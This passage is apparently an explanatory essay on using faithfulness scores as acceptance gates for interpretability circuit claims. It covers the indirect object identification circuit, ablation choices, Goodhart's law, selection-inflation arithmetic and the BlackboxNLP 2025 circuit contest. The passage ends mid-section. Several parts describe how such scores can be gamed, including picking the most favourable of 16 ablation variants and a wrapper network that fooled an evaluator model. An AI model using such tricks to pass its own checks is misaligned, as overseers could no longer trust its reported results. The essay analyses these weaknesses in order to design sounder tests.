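# Faithfulness and completeness scores as acceptance gates for circuit claims under Goodhart pressure

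## Circuit claims, the scores that test them, and what an acceptance gate is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, step by step. Much of the work on language models consists of proposing circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that their proposers say carry out a given behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. A circuit claim consists of a circuit and its proposer's account of what the parts compute. Researchers test these claims with numerical scores. A common score is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model after researchers disable everything outside the circuit.

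An acceptance gate is a fixed test with a score threshold that a claim must meet before it joins a shared body of results that others build on. Gates are most appealing when many people or AI agents propose circuits at once and nobody has time to check each proposal by hand. However, a wrong claim can pass, and contributors who know the rule have a reason to raise the score by whatever means work.

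### A language model as a graph

The usual test subject is GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. Like other transformers, it processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which at first encodes only the token and its position. Twelve layers then add to this stream in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives some earlier tokens more weight than others, or "attends" to them, and adds information from them to the stream at the current position. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the stream at each position separately. The model uses the final stream to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as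 the next token.

Every component writes to the same stream and every later component reads from it, so any component can in principle affect any later one. If components are nodes and these influences are edges, the model is a graph. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, twelve MLP layers, the token input and the logits. Each head has three inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies. Counting these inputs separately gives the graph roughly 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subgraph. Since each edge can be in or out, there are about 2 to the power of 32,000 candidates, so every method for finding circuits has to take shortcuts.

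Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Attention heads and MLP layers are the common units, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses single neurons.

### One task and its published circuit

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". The natural measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researchers generated 100,000 such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model's average logit difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It gave the correct name the higher logit on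 99.3% of the prompts.

One can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, with help from previous token heads, produce the same signal by another route. S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

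Two other groups fit this account less well. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they work against the right answer. Backup name movers normally supply the name only when the ordinary name movers are gone. The researchers found the backups while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all the known ones at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

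The claim leaves out the MLP layers. The researchers tested only a set of attention heads and never intervened on the MLPs, which kept running in every test, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are disabled.

A faithfulness score depends on which heads are in the circuit, not on how they are labelled. Renaming every name mover a "punctuation head" would leave the score unchanged. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) reports a milder real case in an IOI circuit for another small model, Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had labelled one of its heads a previous-token head, but on 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Whatever the right label is, a gate based on faithfulness would not have revealed the problem.

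### Removing a component's contribution

Scoring a circuit requires running the model with everything outside the circuit disabled. There are several ways to do this, and most need a second prompt, called the corrupted input. It keeps the form of the original prompt, the clean input, but removes what the task depends on. For example, in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", no name occurs twice, so there is no right answer.

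Activation patching combines the two. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and stores the activations, the numbers each component outputs. The researcher then runs the model on the clean input, but replaces one component's activation with the stored value and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the component is a name mover, it now carries information about Alice, Tom and Kate into a sentence about Mary and John, and the logit difference drops. If replacing a component's activation changes nothing, the component probably does not matter for this task, or else another component compensates for it.

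Ablation means replacing an activation in order to remove a component's contribution. Three kinds matter most:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over some set of prompts. This deletes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Averaged over corrupted prompts, a name mover's output still carries the information that a name comes next, but no longer which name.
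- Resample ablation substitutes the activation from one corrupted prompt. It is activation patching used for removal, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat the two terms as interchangeable.

For the IOI circuit, the researchers chose mean ablation and averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the fact of repetition, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to work out.

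One can also replace a whole node or a single edge. Replacing a node changes what every later component reads from it, while replacing an edge changes what only one of those components reads.

### Faithfulness as a number

Write m for the measure of behaviour, here the average logit difference. Let m(M) be its value for the full model, m(C) its value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) its value with everything ablated. Normalised faithfulness is

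f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer this form in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because scores of 0 and 1 are easy to interpret. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it reproduces the full model's logit difference.

Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.0. Then f = (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.5 / 3.0, or about 0.83. The circuit passes a gate set at 0.80 but fails one set at 0.85.

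Wang and colleagues calculated faithfulness differently, without subtracting a baseline. The gap between the model's 3.56 and the circuit's average was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so they concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. With this method, the invented circuit scores 3.0 / 3.5, or about 0.86, so the same circuit now passes the 0.85 gate it had just failed.

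The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose a contributor leaves out the negative name movers and the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.4, which makes f equal to 1.3. Whether that is better than 0.83 depends on what the score is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that some researchers use faithfulness to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others use it to find every part that affects the task, helpful or not. The circuit at 1.3 passes a rule that f must be at least 0.80 but fails a rule that f must lie within 0.2 of 1.

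A second version compares whole predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible next token it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weights it by the first probability, and adds up the results; identical distributions give zero. Khadka defines

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's, and KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. If KL_cut is 2.0 and the circuit's divergence is 0.3, f is 0.85.

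The two versions can give very different scores. A circuit that keeps "Mary" 3.5 above "John" but ranks "the" far above both has perfect faithfulness by logit difference and a poor score by KL divergence. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recommends KL divergence because it doesn't require specifying a right and a wrong answer, so it applies to any next-token prediction task. That paper introduced ACDC, an algorithm that prunes a model's graph while keeping the divergence low.

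Faithfulness alone cannot establish that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and it was about as faithful as the full one. They therefore added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model when the same parts are removed from both. It is minimal if every part is necessary for the behaviour. Causal scrubbing, a more demanding test from the same period, swaps every activation that should be interchangeable under a hypothesis and checks whether performance holds.

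### Why parallel work calls for a gate

A small group that finds one circuit a year has time to debate it at length. Haklay and colleagues say such analyses have typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. They built an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, that designs its own experiments and writes up what each component of a known circuit does. Over repeated runs on six tasks, it called its experimental tools 6,382 times. People cannot review that much output as fast as it arrives, and the researchers call manual evaluation a "substantial scalability bottleneck".

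A reviewer also cannot rely on comparing each new claim with a published answer. A new circuit has no published answer, and if the circuit has already been studied, the agent's underlying model may have memorised the answer. Haklay and colleagues found signs of such memorisation in their own agent's model for at least one task.

The field also lacks an agreed way to settle disputes. Mueller and colleagues write that metrics for circuits are "largely not standardized". In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two analyses of the same algorithmic task that both looked valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. They argue that without shared criteria, researchers either suspend judgement or fall back on personal preference. A fixed gate at least holds every researcher to the same prompts, ablation and threshold.

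The closest public parallel to an acceptance gate so far is probably the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on three teams that submitted circuits from eight methods. For each pairing of model and task, the organisers computed faithfulness for nine circuits, which kept between 0.1% and 50% of the model. They combined the results into two scores, one for how strongly the circuits perform the task and one for how closely they match the full model's behaviour. They used private test prompts, and for IOI these contained names and objects that appeared in none of the public data. Neither score had a pass mark, and nobody declared the best-scoring circuits correct, but the contributors knew in advance which two scores would be used.

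Khadka built a faithfulness threshold into the circuit search. A program learns by trial and reward which edges to remove from a pool of 3,000. It receives a small reward for each removal and a heavy penalty once faithfulness drops below a target, so in effect it searches for the smallest circuit that still passes the gate. Khadka acknowledges that a circuit found this way could have high faithfulness and still be an artefact of the reward.

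### Goodhart's law and three ways to pass wrongly

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general worry in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a paper that first appeared in 1975. He examined the British authorities' unhappy experience with a new approach to monetary policy after 1971 and concluded that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". For example, when an authority controls one measure of money, financial institutions can invent new kinds of asset that fall outside it.

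The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states the idea in a form that closely fits an acceptance gate. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts anything with M at or above a threshold c. For circuits, G is whether the claim is right and M is the faithfulness score. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms by which M and G diverge. One, in which the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between M and G, matters less here. The other three each correspond roughly to a way a wrong claim can pass.

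The simplest way for a circuit to pass a gate it should fail is by luck. Suppose a circuit would score 0.82 across all possible IOI prompts and the gate is set at 0.85. On a small sample it may score 0.87 and pass. Samples are often small (Khadka used twenty pairs of prompts for each behaviour), and Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score varied widely between prompts. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as the most basic Goodhart effect, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors. Overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training data, is closely related, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.

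A wrong claim can also pass because a search exploits a flaw in the score. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half. Its average is 3.5, the same as the full model's in the earlier example, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1 even though it matches the model on no prompt. A researcher building a circuit head by head would be unlikely to arrive at this one, but a program that tries thousands of subgraphs and keeps the one with the best average might. Using more prompts reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix this flaw, because the average stays at 3.5.

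Contributors can also game the test deliberately, shaping a claim to pass when they know it is weak or don't care whether it is. If the rules don't specify which ablation to use, they can try several and report the one with the highest score.

Most of the evidence concerns luck and flaws in the score. An honest contributor with a good optimiser and a fixed target can get a misleading score from either.

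## How selection by a fixed score inflates it

Luck and flaws in the score both separate a circuit claim's score from its true quality. In symbols,

S = q + b + e

where S is the score, q is the true quality on the same scale, b is the systematic error that comes from flaws in the score, and e is the sampling noise, or luck. A new set of prompts brings a new e, which is zero on average, but leaves b where it was.

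*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a similar distinction for trained AI systems. It separates error from training on finite data, which corresponds to e, from error due to an objective that fails to capture what the developer wanted, which corresponds to b.

Choosing claims with high scores favors high systematic error and noise as well as high q. Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed. Quality averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while systematic error and noise average 0 with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05. A claim that scores 0.9 is 0.3 above average, and the parts contribute to that 0.3 in proportion to their variances, 4:4:1. On average, 0.13 of it is quality, 0.13 is systematic error and 0.03 is noise, so the claim's expected quality is 0.73. Rescoring it on new prompts would give about 0.87 on average, which removes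 only a fifth of the inflation.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

### The best of many equally good claims

The noise part is the easiest to calculate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score from one prompt to the next, so that an average over n prompts has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose m claims all have the same true quality and no systematic error, and somebody keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true value by at most

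σ√(2 ln m / n)

The proof is short. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is no bigger than the sum of the exponentials for all m claims. If the errors are normal, taking expectations gives

exp(t · E[max e]) ≤ m · exp(t²σ² / 2n)

and therefore E[max e] ≤ (ln m)/t + tσ²/2n. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2n ln m)/σ, and there it equals the formula above. The errors don't have to be independent. Claims scored on the same prompts usually share some of their luck, which makes the actual excess smaller.

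With σ = 0.5, n = 100 and m = 1,000, each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.19. If the errors are independent, the expected excess is about 0.16, because the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If every claim is worth 0.75, the top score is then about 0.91 on average, enough to pass a gate set at 0.9. Each claim submitted alone has about 1 chance in 740 of passing, but the chance that at least one of the thousand passes is about 74%.

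The excess grows slowly with the number of claims. In the same example, it is about 0.08 for the best of ten claims and 0.24 for the best of a million. It falls faster with the number of prompts, halving when that number quadruples. To keep the ceiling on the excess below 0.05, an organiser would need about 1,400 prompts for a thousand claims and 2,800 for a million.

Here, m is the number of candidates scored on the gate's prompts, including discarded ones. If a program scores 1,000 subgraphs and its owner submits only the best, m is 1,000. The formula also assumes that the candidates were chosen before scoring began. A search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next can fit the noise more closely, so its excess may be larger.

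Fresh prompts remove this kind of inflation. If the organiser scores the winning claim once on 100 new prompts, its expected score falls back to 0.75. But new prompts don't remove systematic error, such as the flaw that let logit differences of 7 and 0 average to the model's own 3.5.

### When a stricter gate accepts worse claims

If errors in the score are normally distributed, selection still works to some extent, because a higher score means a higher expected quality. That can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

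Suppose again that quality averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ignore noise. One circuit in a thousand, regardless of quality, triggers a fault in the test that adds 0.5 to its score. A gate at 0.8 accepts about 2.4% of circuits, and only 4% of those accepted triggered the fault. If the gate is raised to 0.95, that share rises to 80%, and the average true quality of the accepted circuits falls from 0.83 to 0.69, because hardly any circuit reaches 0.95 without the fault. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for a relationship that holds at ordinary values but breaks down at extreme ones.

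Maier and colleagues think this sort of breakdown is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument is about training general-purpose AI systems, and it relies on how little anyone knows about the shape of the errors there. For a circuit score, some of the risk is visible in the formula, because normalised faithfulness is a ratio and can become very large when the denominator is close to zero. Suppose a contributor calculates it separately for each of 100 prompts and averages the results. On one prompt, the full model beats the fully ablated model by only 0.01, while the circuit beats the ablated model by 0.5. That prompt's faithfulness is 50, which adds 0.5 to the average. Averaging the logit differences before dividing avoids most of the problem.

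### How many accepted claims are wrong

The share of accepted claims that are wrong depends on both the gate's error rates and the share of submissions that were right to begin with. Suppose that 10% of submissions are right, and that the gate passes 95% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, it passes 95 of the 100 right claims and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so 49% of the 185 accepted claims are wrong. If half of all submissions had been right, under 10% of accepted claims would be wrong. Automated proposals that are easy to generate probably lower the share of right submissions.

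If every contributor now gets ten tries at each claim, almost all of the right claims eventually pass. A wrong claim fails all ten times with probability 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, so 65% of the wrong claims also pass. The accepted results then include 586 wrong claims and 100 right ones, so about 85% of them are wrong.

This calculation assumes that the ten tries are independent, each with a 10% chance. The same claim scored on the same prompts gets the same result, and small changes give similar results, so ten real tries may raise the chance less than ten independent ones would. However, a contributor who sees each score and adjusts the claim in response could do better than with independent tries.

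Requiring a claim to pass on two separate sets of prompts lowers the share of accepted claims that are wrong, provided the wrong ones pass by chance. About 90 right claims and 9 wrong ones would survive, so 9% of the accepted claims would be wrong. If half of the 90 wrong claims that passed once did so because of a systematic error, those 45 would pass again, and about a third of the accepted claims would still be wrong.

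### An earlier case from text classification

Research on saliency methods has shown how far this type of score can differ from what it is meant to measure. These methods explain a text classifier's output by highlighting the words that supposedly mattered most. The ERASER benchmark tests the highlights by removing words, much as a circuit test removes components, and computes two scores. Comprehensiveness is the classifier's confidence in its answer on the full text minus its confidence without the highlighted words. Sufficiency is its confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the full text. (The original benchmark gives sufficiency the opposite sign.) If a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

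Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, inflated both scores without changing the classifier's predictions or highlights on ordinary texts. They exploited the fact that a text with words missing looks different from an ordinary one. They trained a second network to classify an input as a full text, a set of highlighted words or the remainder, and to identify which label the highlights went with. A wrapper then sends full texts to the original classifier. It gives the matching label 100% confidence when the input is the highlighted words alone, and 0% when the input is the remainder.

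The two scores can add up to at most 1. On a dataset of film reviews, the sums changed as follows:

| Highlighting method | Original sum | Sum with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness, which rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights. Sufficiency had less room to rise because the classifier was already 86% confident when given only the highlighted words. On a second dataset of yes/no questions, the average sum rose from 0.05 to 0.88, and one method reached the maximum of 1.

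The random row is the most damaging, because words picked without looking at the classifier scored higher with the wrapper than every method did without it. Hsia and colleagues print identical figures for random words on both datasets, which may be a copying error, but the result also held on three other datasets.

They also attacked a score designed to resist gaming. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator model, trained on randomly masked texts, to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. The researchers highlighted the words in each text that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier had predicted. Given ten such words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself, a small enough drop to escape detection. Keeping the evaluator secret didn't help much. When the researchers trained four imitations of it and chose words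 by majority vote, highlights of 50 or more words also escaped detection.

A contributor to a shared body of circuits normally can't alter the model, so the wrapper is unlikely to appear at an acceptance gate. The underlying weakness still applies, because ablation produces combinations of activations that ordinary text rarely or never does, and a circuit's score can depend on how the model behaves with them.

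Hsia and colleagues consider a benchmark useful if optimising its score, within the rules, brings about the improvement people wanted. They point out that lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, took real advances in computer vision.

### Two scores for a circuit contest

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task offers a way to see what working hard on a circuit score looks like in practice. It used the tasks and scores of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. An entrant ranks all the edges in a model by importance, and the organisers build nine circuits of different sizes from that ranking. Plotting the faithfulness f of each against k, the proportion of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, gives a curve, and MIB derives two scores from it:

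CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve from k = 0 to k = 1, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1 over the same range, and lower is better. MIB joins the points for the nine circuits and the full model with straight lines.

This procedure gives large circuits most of the weight. The circuit with half of the model's edges accounts for 40% of the total, while circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer together account for about 7%. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Slaying the Hydra* because the aim was to find small circuits, and nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by the time a circuit contains half of the edges.

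Outperforming the model improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. If f is 1 at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If f is 2 at every size, CPR is 2 and CMD is 1, which is as bad as the CMD of circuits that recover nothing.

Circuits can outperform the model by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. MIB's way of building circuits encourages this for CPR. When calculating CPR for its baseline methods, MIB ranks edges by signed importance, so the harmful ones come last. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute importance, so it includes strongly harmful edges early.

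The best CPR in the contest for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification was 2.43. Since f must be 1 when the circuit is the whole model, f must have averaged about 2.9 across the smaller circuits. On average, those circuits made the preference for the right name almost three times as strong as it is in the full model, relative to the fully ablated model. The same entry had a CMD of 0.03, which is close to perfect. The two scores must come from different families of circuits, because CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, which here is 1.43. Someone reading the leaderboard might well assume that one circuit had earned both.

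Mueller and colleagues designed CPR to find the parts of a model that help with a task and CMD to find every part that affects performance on it, so neither score is wrong. But a gate built on CPR would be a poor check on whether a circuit explains the model, and it would get worse as contributors got better at raising CPR.

A good CMD is not enough either, because f is based on an average. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) compared circuits with GPT-2 small prompt by prompt, and separately examined the rare prompts where the model picks the wrong name. One circuit was found with Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep by matching the model's full output distribution. With mean ablation, the circuit's faithfulness was 1.49. It agreed with the model on 98% of the prompts the model gets right, but reproduced only 11% of the model's errors. With resample ablation,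 its faithfulness was 1.00, but it still reproduced only 18% of the errors.

Part of the reason is that models tend to make errors on close calls, where small changes tip the answer, but on this task a gap remained after Zhang and colleagues matched right and wrong cases for closeness. When they added 63 pairings of a head and a token position to the published 26-head circuit, it reproduced 75% of the errors on held-out prompts instead of 14%, and lost less than half a percentage point of agreement elsewhere. The original circuit had left out much of what causes the model's errors, yet its average faithfulness in their tests was still 0.96.

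### What the three teams changed

All three teams raised their scores through legitimate work on their methods. The contest paper reports gains and gives no sign of cheating. The teams' own papers record how competent people respond to a known target.

The baseline was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance instead of patching edges one by one. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the importance scores from three variants of edge attribution patching and added a fourth set from Edge Pruning, initialized with the EAP-IG scores. On GPT-2 small, this raised CPR on the private test prompts from 1.89 to 2.43 but did not improve CMD.

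They chose the settings for the pruning step with an automatic search that minimised CMD minus CPR on the validation prompts, so the search directly optimised the contest's two scores. If both scores came from the same circuits, overshooting the model would gain nothing, because beyond f = 1 every increase in CPR brings an equal increase in CMD. With a separate ranking for each score, the search can raise CPR without raising CMD.

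For each task, MIB has a public test set that entrants can download and use to try out ideas, and private test prompts that they never see. On GPT-2 small, the circuits found by Mondorf and colleagues had a higher CPR on the private prompts (2.43) than on the public ones (2.23). If their gains had come from fitting the public prompts, the private scores should have been lower. The overshoot is a stable property of the circuits, as one would expect of a systematic effect.

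Luck matters more for multiple-choice questions, where the public and private test sets have only 50 prompts each. Two of the team's methods tied at 0.99 on the public set, then scored 1.16 and 0.79 on the private one. Given that gap, the winning margin on this task, 1.19 against a baseline of 1.15, means very little. Comparisons with the baselines need care in any case, because the tables of private results in the contest paper by Arad and colleagues list baseline scores that match MIB's public ones, such as 1.85 for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small instead of 1.89.

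Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG importance scores and changed how to build circuits from them. They made three changes:

- They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose effect was not reliably positive or negative. On GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had changed sign at least once.
- They reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores, and tuned the share separately for each model and task.
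- They replaced the usual greedy procedure, which adds one edge at a time, with an optimisation that looks for the best connected set of edges as a whole.

On the validation prompts for GPT-2 small, the first change, filtering out unreliable edges, improved CPR from 2.93 to 3.19 but worsened CMD from 0.041 to 0.097. On Qwen-2.5, a larger model, CPR again improved, but CMD became eleven times worse. The team therefore submitted one combination of changes for CPR and another for CMD, which the rules allowed.

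Their results may also contain a trace of selection by luck. Nikankin and colleagues chose their combinations on the validation prompts and then reported scores on the public test prompts. Subtracting the greedy baseline's CPR from that of the chosen method gives these margins:

| Model and task | Margin on validation prompts | Margin on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.25 | 0.02 |
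| Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2, indirect objects | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The margin shrank in all six cases, from an average of 0.15 to 0.02. Selection would produce this pattern, but so could a difference between the prompts in the two sets. The prompts probably do differ, because the baseline's score on GPT-2 small fell from 2.93 to 2.49 even though nobody had selected the baseline. The validation set for indirect objects also has 10,000 prompts, so if the team used all of them, there should have been little noise to select on. Selection on noise is a better explanation for the multiple-choice results, where the validation set has 50 prompts.

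Researchers still use both scores after the contest. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD for a new method, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports CMD. If researchers keep choosing between methods on the same public prompts, the m in the selection formula becomes the number of variants the whole field has tried.

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), from the third team, scored whole paths from input to output and gave each edge the summed scores of the paths that use it. The method reached a CPR of 2.24 on GPT-2 small but 0.35 on Qwen-2.5, barely above the 0.28 of a random ranking. The team suspects that its search found too few paths in the larger model.

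Brunello and colleagues entered two versions of the method. The first removes a path's contribution outright. The second replaces it with what the path would have carried on a corrupted prompt, which is also how MIB ablates the edges outside a circuit. They expected the second to do better because it matched the test. On GPT-2 small, the first scored 0.72 and the second 2.24.

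## How the choice of ablation changes the faithfulness score

A circuit has no faithfulness score until someone decides what will replace the rest of the model, and different replacements make different networks.

The choice of ablation can change which edges belong in a circuit even when researchers know exactly how the model works. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr compiled from a program, without training. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and cutting the edge does no harm. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

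The 2023 paper that introduced ACDC counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but tested three search methods that used or approximated resample ablation. The methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit to match resample ablation and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same question comes up for indirect object identification. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to include the components that produce that information. Both tests are valid, but they test different claims.

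### Six choices

Miller and colleagues list six decisions that define an ablation test:

- Granularity: the parts can be layers, attention heads, neurons or something finer.
- Component type: the test can replace nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output.
- Replacement value: the test can use zero, mean or resample ablation, or add random noise to the input.
- Token positions: the test can keep a head only at the positions that the claim names, or treat all positions alike.
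- Direction: the researcher can start from a clean prompt and destroy information, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore it.
- Set: the intervention can target the circuit or everything outside it.

The last two choices determine what counts as success. If a researcher runs a clean prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit, a good circuit maintains the model's performance. If the researcher runs a corrupted prompt and copies clean activations into the circuit, a good circuit restores that performance. Both tests measure how closely the output matches the full model's, but the second is easier to pass in one respect, because the clean signal can leave the circuit through edges that the claim doesn't include.

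Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies also measured different things at the output, such as the logit difference or the share of correct answers.

### Re-tests of published circuits

The 87% that Wang and colleagues published for their circuit in 2022 came from one combination of these choices. They used mean ablation on nodes, kept each head only at the positions named in the claim, and computed the averages from about seven prompts per template. In 2024, Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit in other ways:

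| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (clearly so for nodes, not statistically significant for edges) |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Average activations over more prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage, instead of dividing the average logit differences | Much higher |

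The circuit also scored higher on prompts where the indirect object was the second name in the sentence than on prompts where it was the first.

The first row raises a problem for the published figure. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, but node ablation keeps every connection between two retained heads, including those the claim omits. Ablating edges at the named positions tests the claim most closely, and it gave a median score well over 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below zero.

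Averaging before or after dividing can change the score even without extreme prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. The gap can be far larger on the real prompts, because a few of them had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

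Miller and colleagues also re-tested a circuit by Heimersheim and Janiak, who had studied how a four-layer model fills in argument names in the documentation of a Python function. The original test used resample ablation on nodes, treated all positions alike, and counted how often the model's top choice was correct. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, mean ablation gave much better scores than resample ablation. Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more or less than they did, depending on which of these two edge ablations they had tried.

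Keeping the circuit only at its named positions lowered the scores for the docstring circuit, while treating all positions alike lowered them for the indirect object circuit. Neither option is therefore the stricter test for every circuit.

A third case shows how a replacement value can lower a circuit's score. The model has to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With everything mean-ablated, it is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation, the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. They push the model toward that sport, so both the fully ablated model and the circuit score 0%. The original study was only meant to find where the model recalls the fact, so this result doesn't refute it, but a gate that used resample ablation would have rejected the circuit.

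### Raising a score without changing the circuit

If the gate requires only "faithfulness of at least 0.9", a contributor can ablate nodes or edges, use mean or resample ablation, distinguish token positions or not, and average in either of two orders. These choices give 16 scores for one circuit, and the contributor can report the highest. Varying the granularity, the output measure and the prompts used to compute the average gives still more scores.

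This advantage would probably hold on a new set of prompts, because the differences that Miller and colleagues found between tests were mostly consistent.

Some ablation choices should follow from the claim. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit described by edges with edge ablation, and testing a circuit described by token positions by ablating at those positions. This is sensible advice for researchers, but as a rule for a gate it lets contributors choose their test by how they describe the circuit. An organiser would therefore have to fix the form of the claim, as well as the replacement value, the prompts used for averages and the output measure.

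### When the replacement value is itself optimised

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to settle the choice of replacement value. They set an ablated component to whatever constant does the least damage:

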